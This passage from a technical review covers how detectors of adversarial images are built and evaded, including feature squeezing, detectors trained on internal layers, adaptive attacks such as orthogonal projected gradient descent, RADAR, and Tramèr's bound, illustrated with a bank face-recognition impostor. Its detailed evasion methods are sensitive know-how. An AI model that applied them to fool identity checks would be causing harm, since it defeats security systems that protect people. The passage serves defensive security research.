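Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing against an attack, devised by He and colleagues, that adds the squeezing score to the attacker's loss. The untargeted version fooled both the classifier and the detector on 68% of MNIST images when the changes could be of any size, and on 1% when Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to an L-infinity distance of 0.3. Clipping is a mild test because an attacker who searched within that limit from the start might do better.

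### What the squeezed label reveals

In the face example, the system labeled the image B before squeezing and A afterwards. If the attacker started from a photograph of A, squeezing has recovered the original class, as it often does. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone raised the share of correctly classified adversarial images from 2.27% to 77.27%, averaged over the eleven attacks, but the share was only 38% for the fast gradient sign method. Smoothing also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so some label changes are due to the blur rather than an attack.

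Even when the squeezed label is right, it only identifies what the picture showed before the attack. The impostor and the security tester in the bank example both start from A's photograph, so their images get the same label after squeezing. The label also doesn't show whether the attacker was aiming for B.

### Networks trained on adversarial examples

Feature squeezing relies on fixed operations and a single threshold. In 2017, several groups tried training a network to recognise adversarial examples directly.

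Grosse and colleagues did this within the classifier by adding a class for adversarial examples, so a digit classifier would have eleven outputs instead of ten. They trained the model on ordinary data together with adversarial examples labelled with the new class. On two of their three datasets, the model put more than 80% of adversarial examples in that class. On the third it seldom did, but an attacker needed perturbations 150% larger to mislead it. When small perturbations escaped detection, the model often gave the correct class anyway. Examples computed on a substitute model were easier to detect than those computed on the defended one. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks, which take more computation, can defeat the method. Xu and colleagues add that changing the classifier in this way lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

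Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network that classifies the same image as ordinary or adversarial. The bank could add such a network to an existing system without retraining the classifier, but the network has to detect the perturbation from the pixels alone.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, instead attached a small network to one of the classifier's intermediate layers, where a perturbation too faint to see may already have altered many values. They trained it as follows:

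1. Train the classifier on ordinary images, then freeze its weights.
2. Use one chosen attack to compute an adversarial version of every training image.
3. Feed both versions through the classifier and pass the values at the chosen layer to the detector.
4. Train the detector to output 0 for the original and 1 for the altered version.

Training the detector doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues trained the detector on 45,000 images and an adversarial version of each. Carlini and Wagner confirmed a detection rate of 99% on simple attacks, then evaded the detector completely with an attack that used full knowledge of it.

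The best layer for attaching the detector depends on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to guess which layer to use. For DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary, Metzen and colleagues attached the detector to a deeper layer than for the other attacks.

### Why trained detectors may miss unfamiliar attacks

A detector learns to separate the ordinary images in its training set from the altered ones, and it can use any difference between them. The fast gradient sign method creates an obvious difference because it moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε. With ε = 0.03, a flat grey area of 0.50 becomes a mixture of 0.47 and 0.53. A network that learns to recognise this two-valued pattern can do very well on the training attack without learning anything about adversarial examples in general. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation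 in the same area might not produce the pattern, since it might change a few pixels noticeably and the rest hardly at all.

The size of the perturbation could cause the same problem. With ε = 0.01 in the grey area above, the grain is only a third as strong as before and may be too weak for the network to detect, given what it learned in training. Xu and colleagues also consider trained detectors prone to overfitting, meaning that they fit their training attacks too closely to work well on others.

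In a more favourable result, Metzen and colleagues report that detectors trained on one attack also worked on similar and weaker ones. However, a weaker attack doesn't necessarily make smaller changes. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Xu and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method fooled the classifier on 85% of images with an average L2 distance of 0.863, while the basic iterative method fooled it on 92% with a distance of only 0.368. A detector trained on the subtler iterative attack may easily detect the cruder one, but the reverse is probably harder.

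Adding more attacks to the training set helps only against attacks the defender already knows. Metzen and colleagues also trained a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. The marks that attacks leave limit a detector, but other classifiers use them to identify the attack method.

### Response profiles of vision-language models

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presents a detector that is meant to use signals that different attacks have in common. It works with models similar to CLIP, which turn images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. Such a model classifies a picture by measuring its similarity to phrases like "a photo of a ship" and picking the closest. An attacker can alter the picture so that the wrong phrase is the closest match. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reason that this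 will also disturb the picture's similarity to many other phrases that the attacker wasn't thinking about.

Their detector compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It reduces the 70 similarities to a profile of 43 numbers. Of these, 28 describe the individual categories, for example the average and highest similarity in each. Others measure whether related prompts get similar values. If A_ij is the strength of the link between prompts i and j, and s_i is the image's similarity to prompt i, the detector computes

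E = Σ A_ij (s_i − s_j)², summed over linked pairs

Two closely related prompts with similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 add 0.0001 times the strength of their link. If the second similarity falls to 0.15, they add a hundred times as much. The profile also includes Mahalanobis distances from the similarities of ordinary images, and measures of how far the similarities change when the defender slightly shifts or blurs the image or adjusts its contrast. A small network then learns to separate ordinary profiles from adversarial ones, while the vision-language model stays fixed.

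In a test with PGD on CIFAR-10, the category measures, together with two general features, caught 74.1% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the measures based on altered copies of the image, which use the same idea as feature squeezing, raised the detection rate to 88.25%, the largest single improvement. The full profile reached 92.85%. The measures based on altered copies are also the slow part of the detector. The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a check of the model's confidence.

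Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector only on PGD images and tested it on four other attacks. For each attack, the table shows the range of AUC values across nine combinations of three datasets and three versions of the image model. The last column is for a simple baseline that uses only the model's highest class probability and needs no adversarial training examples.

| Attack in the test | Trained on that attack | Trained only on PGD | Confidence alone |
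|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.68–99.95% | 90.35–98.71% | 58.27–99.98% |
| MI-FGSM | 94.65–99.95% | 92.39–99.50% | 68.83–99.88% |
| Flow | 99.17–99.93% | 90.13–96.60% | 68.05–99.45% |
| AutoAttack | 91.04–99.87% | 92.20–99.81% | 88.20–99.96% |

The detector learned more than the marks of PGD, although some of the four attacks resemble PGD more than others. MI-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum, and it used the same L-infinity budget, step size and number of steps as PGD. AutoAttack normally combines several attacks, but the Tiny-ImageNet experiment used a simpler 20-step mode, which produced the highest result in the PGD-only column. Flow is a better test because it warps the image instead of changing each pixel's brightness independently. On Flow, training only on PGD lowered results by up to 9.6 percentage points. The experiment didn't vary the perturbation budget,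 so it doesn't show whether the detector would miss smaller changes.

The confidence baseline did better than the PGD-trained detector in ten of the 36 combinations, eight of them on Tiny-ImageNet. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, the baseline did much worse throughout. The response profile's main advantage is therefore its greater consistency.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that took the detector into account. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 82.4% against PGD, 78.6% against Carlini-Wagner and 76.9% against Flow. On STL-10, it was 86.0%, 81.4% and 84.1%, respectively. Four detectors based on distances and densities all did worse under attacks aimed at them, averaging at most 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on STL-10.

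These results are hard to interpret as a measure of security. The paper doesn't give the loss used in the attacks or the weight that loss put on evading the detector, so it's unclear how strongly the attacks were optimized to evade it. The paper also gives no true positive rates at a low false positive rate for this test. If the scores of ordinary and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 76.9% would catch about 27% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. The same assumption gives 93% for the full profile without a detector-aware attack, close to the measured 92.85%.

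### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that reads a classifier's internal values depends on that classifier. If a bank replaces its face recognition network, the values at each layer will have different meanings, and the old detector may be useless. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposes a way to keep most of the old detector.

GraphRectify takes values from four stages of the classifier and converts each stage into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It links the nodes according to their similarity, lets linked nodes exchange information, and computes the probability that the image is adversarial. When the classifier changes, the part that processes the links stays fixed. Only the conversion into nodes is trained again, together with a small correction:

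corrected node = new node + 0.1 × tanh( R(new node, old node) )

The old node comes from running the same image through the old classifier, and R is a small trained network. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can shift each number by at most 0.1. The new node therefore remains the main source of information, but the bank has to keep running its old classifier alongside the new one.

Every final test used attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The tests covered three datasets, three changes of network and five amounts of training data for the new network. GraphRectify averaged an AUC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. Reusing the old detector without any retraining gave 29.9%, meaning that it usually ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. The mismatch between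 the networks explains much of this, but the attacks also lowered the detector's scores on adversarial images.

GraphRectify's advantage over training from scratch depends on the dataset and the amount of training data. With 1% of the training data available for the new network, GraphRectify did worse, at 76.4% against 78.9%. With all the data, its AUC was 91.8%. Averaged over all amounts of data, its gain was largest on SVHN, at 93.8% against 81.9%, but on STL-10 it did worse than training from scratch, at 78% against about 80%. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify judged 70.8% of inputs correctly.

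The attacks here are better documented than those on the response profiles. The attacker maximises

classifier's error − detector's loss for the answer "ordinary"

with equal weight on both terms. The second term is small when the detector believes the image is ordinary, so the attacker gains by lowering it. But an attacker could also try other weights. The classifier got only about 9% of the attacked images right, which suggests there was room to put less effort into fooling it and more into evading the detector. Oddly, the 100-step attack was easier to detect than the one-step attack, with AUCs of 91.2% and 83.6%. The extra steps may have gone mostly into making the classifier's answer more wrong, in which case the longer attack was a poor test of the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that they tested only L-infinity perturbations and convolutional networks, and they call for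 stronger adaptive attacks.

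## Attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The usual approach is to combine both aims in one loss and minimise it, as in the attack on GraphRectify:

J(x′) = L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, and g is the detector's score, with zero as the threshold for flagging an image. The attacker chooses λ, the weight on evading the detector.

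Suppose the impostor at the bank, who starts from a photograph of A and wants the answer B, could reach three altered photographs within the budget:

| Photograph | L | g | J at λ = 0.1 | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as B, flagged | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Classified as A, accepted | 2.5 | −4.0 | 2.10 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Classified as B, accepted | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

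Only the last photograph fools both models and gets the impostor in, and it has the lowest J only when λ is between about 0.33 and 0.56. At λ = 0.1 the attack selects the flagged photograph, and at λ = 1 it selects the one that the classifier still assigns to A. A researcher who tried only λ = 1 would report that the attack had failed, even though the last photograph would have succeeded.

At λ = 1, the attack uses so much of its perturbation budget pushing the detector's score unnecessarily far below the threshold that it has too little left to change the class. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

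Even with a good loss, the search can fail because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, involving a classifier rather than a detector. The classifier keeps only the largest values in each layer, so its output jumps after tiny changes to the input and its gradients are nearly useless. Its designers had also trained it on adversarial examples, and reported that it classified 50% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image to find the overall slope, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

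One successful attack proves that someone can evade a defence, but researchers may fail to find one only because they searched badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore requires that an adaptive attack come after the designers have completely specified the defence, and that only the threat model restrict the attacker. The paper also recommends counting the best of several attacks on each image. If one attack works on half of the images and another works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds.

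### Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors with a targeted version of their L2 attack. Even when the attacker was unaware of the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had claimed.

The internal-layer network of Metzen and colleagues had caught 99% of simple attacks. On the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary ones. They found this detector very difficult to train, so its designers might have done somewhat better. Li and Li's detector applied principal component analysis to hidden layers and passed each image through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject it. On the stronger attack, the chain wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary MNIST digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

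Feinman and colleagues' density score treats low density as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as less suspicious than the photographs they were made from, a problem that no choice of threshold could have fixed.

The principal-component detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on MNIST because of the black border around each digit, a result of how the dataset's makers centred the digits. The last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe the border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, so even a slight brightening of the border produces an enormous score. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial images on that dataset. On MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by leaving the later components unchanged.

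To attack detectors that are neural networks, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". The extra class's logit is the largest ordinary logit multiplied by the sum of 1 and the detector's output. If the logits for A, B and C are 3, 6 and 1 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class's logit is 9, so the combined model labels the image adversarial. If the output is −0.5, that logit is 3, and the model labels the image B. An image from another class that the combined model labels B therefore fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

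When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, these attacks nearly always succeeded, so the success rate is less informative than how much larger the changes had to be. The table gives the mean L2 distance between each original image and its adversarial version.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
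| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on internal layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

If the change is spread evenly over a digit, a distance of 2.05 changes each pixel by 0.07, 2.26 by 0.08 and 3.81 by 0.14. The extra class therefore barely increased the change the attacker had to make, whereas the density score forced changes that people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.227 changes each colour value by about one of the 255 brightness steps, and 1.1 changes it by about five, which is still invisible.

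Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout uncertainty failed. It used the combined classifier described above, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. No single weight could balance the uncertainty score against the logits, because the score depends on class probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during the search, while logits change much less.

They then dropped the uncertainty score from the objective and fixed several copies of the network, each with different units switched off. They looked for an image that all the copies assigned to the target class, because when the copies agree, the uncertainty is also low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, dropout would have seemed to stop most informed attackers.

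Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten detectors they didn't completely break. They describe the distortion of 3.68 it required on MNIST as the largest for any of the detectors, although they report 3.81 for the density score. Unlike the density score, dropout also worked on CIFAR-10.

Attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well. To simulate them, Carlini and Wagner usually gave the attacker and the defender different halves of the training data. Against the extra-class detector, 98% of the attacks succeeded with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended model. Examples computed against one dropout network fooled the other network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with about 15% more distortion. An image that gets past a detector is therefore poor evidence that the attacker had access to the detector's parameters.

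### Combinations of weak detectors

If each detector makes an attack slightly harder, several together might make it much harder. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They started from 100 random test images per dataset, left out those the classifier already got wrong, and assumed an attacker with full knowledge.

The first combination was feature squeezing, with bit-depth reduction and median smoothing as the two squeezers. On MNIST, bit-depth reduction that rounded every pixel to black or white raised the mean L2 distortion an attack needed from 1.38 to 3.86. Median smoothing with a 3 by 3 window did not raise it, with a mean of 1.29. He and colleagues found adversarial versions of every digit that defeated both squeezers together, with a mean distortion of 4.76, only 23% more than for bit-depth reduction alone.

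They also evaded the combination of both squeezers on every CIFAR-10 image, with a mean distortion of 0.601. The adversarial images had an average squeezing score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the original photographs. Evading bit-depth reduction alone had taken a larger distortion, 0.945, probably because the search was poor. An image that keeps the same wrong class through both squeezers also keeps it through one, so the combination should not be easier to evade than either part. Distortions like these are upper limits on what an attacker needs, since a better attack could find smaller ones.

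The MNIST result also depends on the threshold. He and colleagues counted a digit as undetected if it scored below 0.3076, the most accurate threshold in earlier tests of the detector. Xu and colleagues later used 0.0029 on MNIST, which would probably have caught most of these digits, since they scored 0.209 on average. The lower threshold doesn't make the detector secure, because an attacker can aim for a lower score, as the detector-aware attack in the previous section did. On CIFAR-10, the threshold Xu and colleagues used was far above the scores of the adversarial images.

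He et al. next attacked a defense that looks for disagreement among 21 digit classifiers. One classifier was trained on all ten digits, and the others on subsets that attacks tend to confuse. For every image, the attack made all the relevant classifiers agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit, with 81% more distortion than was needed to fool a single classifier.

The last combination joined three detectors from different groups: the separate network of Gong and colleagues, the internal-layer network of Metzen and colleagues, and the density score. It flagged an image if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, evading all three took a mean distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 to fool an undefended classifier.

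He and colleagues think that combining detectors adds little because images that evade one often evade the others. Of the images computed against Gong's detector, 96% also evaded the density score, but only 43% evaded Metzen's detector. Of those computed against Metzen's detector, 51% evaded Gong's. The 96% is weak evidence about combinations in general, because the density score hardly works on CIFAR-10. About half of the attacks failed to transfer between Gong's and Metzen's detectors, so if an attacker targeted only one, the other would often catch the attack. The attacker in the main test avoided this by targeting all three detectors at once.

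### Later detectors with adaptive tests

These results changed how researchers tested their defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, some of them detectors, and circumvented all thirteen, although nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't respond. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

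One of the thirteen was the noise test of Roth and colleagues, which looks for a class whose logit gains abnormally on that of the chosen class under noise. In the earlier example of a photograph of A altered to pass as B, A gained 2.5. That is A's lead over B under noise plus B's lead over A without it:

(4.5 − 5) + (6 − 3) = −0.5 + 3 = 2.5

The first part is large when noise tends to change the classifier's answer, and the second is large when the classifier is very confident without noise. PGD makes the classifier as confident as it can, which raises the second part, so the test caught it. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images end up close to the boundary between two classes. This raises the first part, and the test caught this attack too.

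Roth and colleagues had also tried a version of PGD that makes images resistant to noise. This lowers the first part, but the attack still aimed for high confidence, which raised the second part. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for an altered image with the same logits, so that the classifier would be about as confident as it normally is.

The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. At the same budget, the new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged their new objective over noise, the detector caught none. Since it flags some ordinary images, it flagged the altered images less often than real ones. Tramèr and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on a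 classifier trained against adversarial examples, and they leave open how well the detector would work in that case.

They saw the same misconception in a detector by Hu and colleagues, and they broke that detector with an attack built specifically for it. In both cases, the designers had mistaken peculiarities of the standard attacks for properties of all adversarial examples.

A third defence, by Li and colleagues, combined three networks and a large random component with a step that rejects unusual outputs. On MNIST, a few thousand random changes per image brought accuracy below 50%. The changes mattered little, because the classifier's scores varied so much from run to run that it misclassified an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. Someone could get a wrong answer by submitting the same unaltered image repeatedly. There would then be no perturbation to detect, and only the record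 of submissions would look suspicious.

### Pursuing the two aims separately

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid perturbation waste by dropping the weighted sum, so there is no λ to choose. At each step, their selective attack lowers either the classifier's loss, if the classifier doesn't yet output the target class, or the detector's score, if it does.

A step towards one aim can still undo progress towards the other. Their second attack, orthogonal projected gradient descent, removes from each step the part that would affect the other aim. For example, in a two-pixel image, the classifier's loss might have gradient (3, 1) and the detector's score gradient (−1, 1). A step against (3, 1) lowers the loss but raises the detector's score, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 is negative. Removing the part along (−1, 1) leaves (2, 2). A small step against (2, 2) still lowers the loss but leaves the detector's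 score almost unchanged, because 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 0.

They tested the attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot detector plants patterns in the classifier that attacks tend to find, and flags images whose internal values match them.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a network on the classifier's internal values.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that works on a transformed image.
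- SPAM, named after its steganalysis features, looks at differences between neighbouring pixels.

They tested SPAM on ImageNet and the other detectors on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector, using the better of the two attack methods, except for SPAM, where they ran only the orthogonal one.

| Detector | Designers' tests | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
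|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The paper's headline result, 0% accuracy with a 0% detection rate, therefore applies at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. With the smaller budget of 0.01, Dense Layer Analysis still stopped 17% of the selective attacks and 63% of the orthogonal ones. The last column uses a threshold so strict that it would reject half of all clean inputs, and most attacks still succeeded. The success rate against the honeypot detector at that threshold is more than 99.9% in the paper's text, but 92% or 93% in its table.

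The SPAM result is less direct than the other three because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector, replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, and left out a richer set of features that the designers had also proposed. For the honeypot detector and Dense Layer Analysis, they used the designers' trained models and sent the designers the adversarial images. Both groups of designers confirmed that the attack worked.

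### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

Defenders can respond by training the detector on the attacks that beat it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) does this with a method called RADAR. The classifier stays fixed, and the detector is a second network with the same architecture and two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". The detector first learns to recognise standard PGD images. Each batch in the second phase then mixes benign images with new orthogonal attacks on the current classifier and detector, so the attacks change as the detector improves.

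Before the second phase, the detectors separated PGD images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a 50-class part of ImageNet. Against the orthogonal attack, their average AUC was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on the other two datasets. After the second phase, it was at least 0.98 on all three. At a false positive rate of 5%, at most 6% of the orthogonal or selective attacks succeeded against any of the six detector architectures. Lapid and colleagues also report 99.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they report 89.8% for ContraNet, a detector built around an image generator, and 0% for three of the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues had broken.

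Two details suggest that the attacks in these tests were weak. The stated step size was 0.03, nearly half the main budget of 16/255 (about 0.063), which may be too coarse to find an image that only just passes. Attacks also tended to succeed less often as the budget grew. A good search should never do worse with a larger budget, because the smaller changes are still allowed.

When Lapid and colleagues attacked their own detector, RADAR, the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps, and they interpret this as resilience. Attacks on the classifier with the jumping output also failed until Tramèr and colleagues changed the search. Near-perfect detection would also be remarkable given Tramèr's 2022 proof that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against applying their attack to new detectors without adapting it, and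 RADAR's designers used the same family of attacks for training and testing. The RADAR results all come from its designers, so they can't replace an attack by outsiders who study the detector for weaknesses.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report more modest results for a similar idea. Their detector, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to identify the original class of altered images. During training, the attack searches for images that the classifier assigns to a wrong target class and the verifier also misclassifies. It also pushes the classifier's internal values toward the target class's "signature", a pattern typical of ordinary images of that class.

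In use, the detector's score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. If the classifier's answer is B and the verifier assigns B a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of ordinary images exceed it. The table shows how many successful targeted attacks got past the verifier and past four simpler detectors that the researchers attacked in the same way.

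| Images | Verifier, L-infinity PGD | Verifier, L2 attack | Simpler detectors, L-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 98.0–100% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0–98.6% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7–100% |

Training on adaptive attacks produced nearly all of the benefit. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures made detection slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, 57.2% of attacks got past the full verifier, compared with 51.1% for a verifier trained without signatures. However, the signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

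The verifier did about equally well against two attacks it had not seen in training. Both used the same L-infinity budget of 8/255 as the training attack, so these results don't show much about how it handles unfamiliar kinds of change. The L2 attack had a limit of 3.0, which is loose for small images. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74, so the L2 attacker could make every change open to the L-infinity attacker and many others. For STL-10 photographs at their original 96 by 96 pixels, the same change gives a distance of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is tighter. This may be why the verifier did so much better against the L2 attack on STL-10, and it makes the L2 results hard to compare across datasets.

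Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed both the verifier and the attacks on it, and their comparison with other detectors did not include RADAR. Even in their own tests, more than half of the successful L-infinity attacks evaded the verifier on each of the three datasets.

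## What detection rates mean and what mathematics says about them

Researchers report a detector's performance as an AUC, a detection rate at some false positive rate, or "robust accuracy". These figures measure different things, and a detector can do very well on one and still be useless to a bank that installs it.

### AUC and low false positive rates

The AUC, the chance that an adversarial image scores higher than an ordinary one, takes in every possible threshold, including many that would reject half of the bank's customers. Two detectors can therefore share an AUC of 90% and behave quite differently:

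- Detector P gives 90% of adversarial images a higher score than any ordinary image, and the remaining 10% a lower score than any ordinary image.
- Detector Q gives every adversarial image a higher score than 90% of ordinary images. The other ordinary images, perhaps heavily compressed photographs, score higher still.

At a false positive rate of 5%, detector P catches 90% of adversarial images and detector Q catches none. Q misses them all because its threshold has to lie among the scores of the compressed photographs, which are higher than the score of any adversarial image.

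### Base rates

Suppose the bank receives one million sign-in photographs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the adversarial photographs and 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 flags, about 0.2%, are correct.

When the bank's detector flags a photograph, the chance that the photograph is adversarial rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 527, because the detector is 19 times as likely to flag an adversarial photograph as an ordinary one (95% divided by 5%). The same detector looks much more reliable in a typical experiment. If half of the test images are adversarial, 95% of its flags are correct.

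A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more adversarial images. If the scores of ordinary and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones has an AUC of 99%. The table shows what that detector would do with the bank's million photographs at other thresholds.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct |
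|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 83% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 33 | 100 | 25% |

Even with an AUC of 99%, the bank would have to miss two-thirds of the attacks before a quarter of its flags were correct.

Researchers also have trouble measuring such low rates. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a single flagged image amounts to 0.01%. If a detector flags none of them, its real false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 300 false flags per million clean images.

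How much false flags matter depends on what the bank does with flagged photographs. Asking 50,000 customers to take another photograph may be acceptable. If staff instead spent one minute on each flagged photograph, the work would take about 835 hours.

All of this treats the true positive rate as a fixed property of the detector. An impostor who submits 20 altered photographs, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An impostor who knows the detector can search for a photograph that works instead of relying on luck. The bank therefore also needs to know how well the detector does on the photograph hardest to detect among those an attacker could find.

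### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a measure for this worst case. He treats classifier and detector as one system f, which outputs either a class or "reject". For an ordinary input x with correct class y, the system succeeds at budget ε if it meets two conditions:

- It classifies x itself correctly.
- For every altered input x′ within distance ε of x, it either outputs y or rejects x′.

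The robust risk with detection is the share of ordinary inputs on which the system fails:

risk(ε) = P[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor "reject" for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. The first condition prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everything. Under the second, the system fails if a single bad x′ gets past it, however many others it catches.

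Few papers on detectors report this figure, but one can often bound it:

risk(ε) ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + ordinary error

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs the detector misses, and the ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs the classifier gets wrong. Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 19%, and a classifier with an ordinary error of 5%. These three rates sum to 44%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. It could be higher, because the sum counts an unaltered image twice if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector flags it.

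The bound holds only if the false negative rate comes from the strongest possible attack. With a rate measured on a fixed attack, the sum shows what the paper's result would imply if no attacker could do better.

An AUC alone gives no useful bound. Detectors P and Q both have an AUC of 90%, and the lowest possible sum of their false positive and false negative rates is 10%. For a detector with the same AUC but normally distributed scores, the lowest sum is about 36%. Tramèr therefore left out papers that reported only AUC.

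Robust risk measures whether attacks succeed, not whether the system detects them. A classifier that labelled all altered photographs correctly would have zero robust risk without flagging any as attacks. A defender who wants to learn about attackers therefore also needs detection rates.

### From a detector to a slow classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting an attack can be only so much easier than undoing it, even though a detector just has to notice that something is wrong. Any detector with ordinary error α and robust risk β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects, with ordinary error of at most α and robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2.

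The classifier handles a possibly altered input x′ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it outputs a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x′, search for any input w within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and return the class it gives w.
3. If no such input exists, return a random class.

To see why this works, take an ordinary input x on which the detector succeeds at distance ε, and let the attacker move it by at most ε/2, to x′. If the detector accepts x′, its answer is correct, because x′ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search must find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input w instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far w can be from x:

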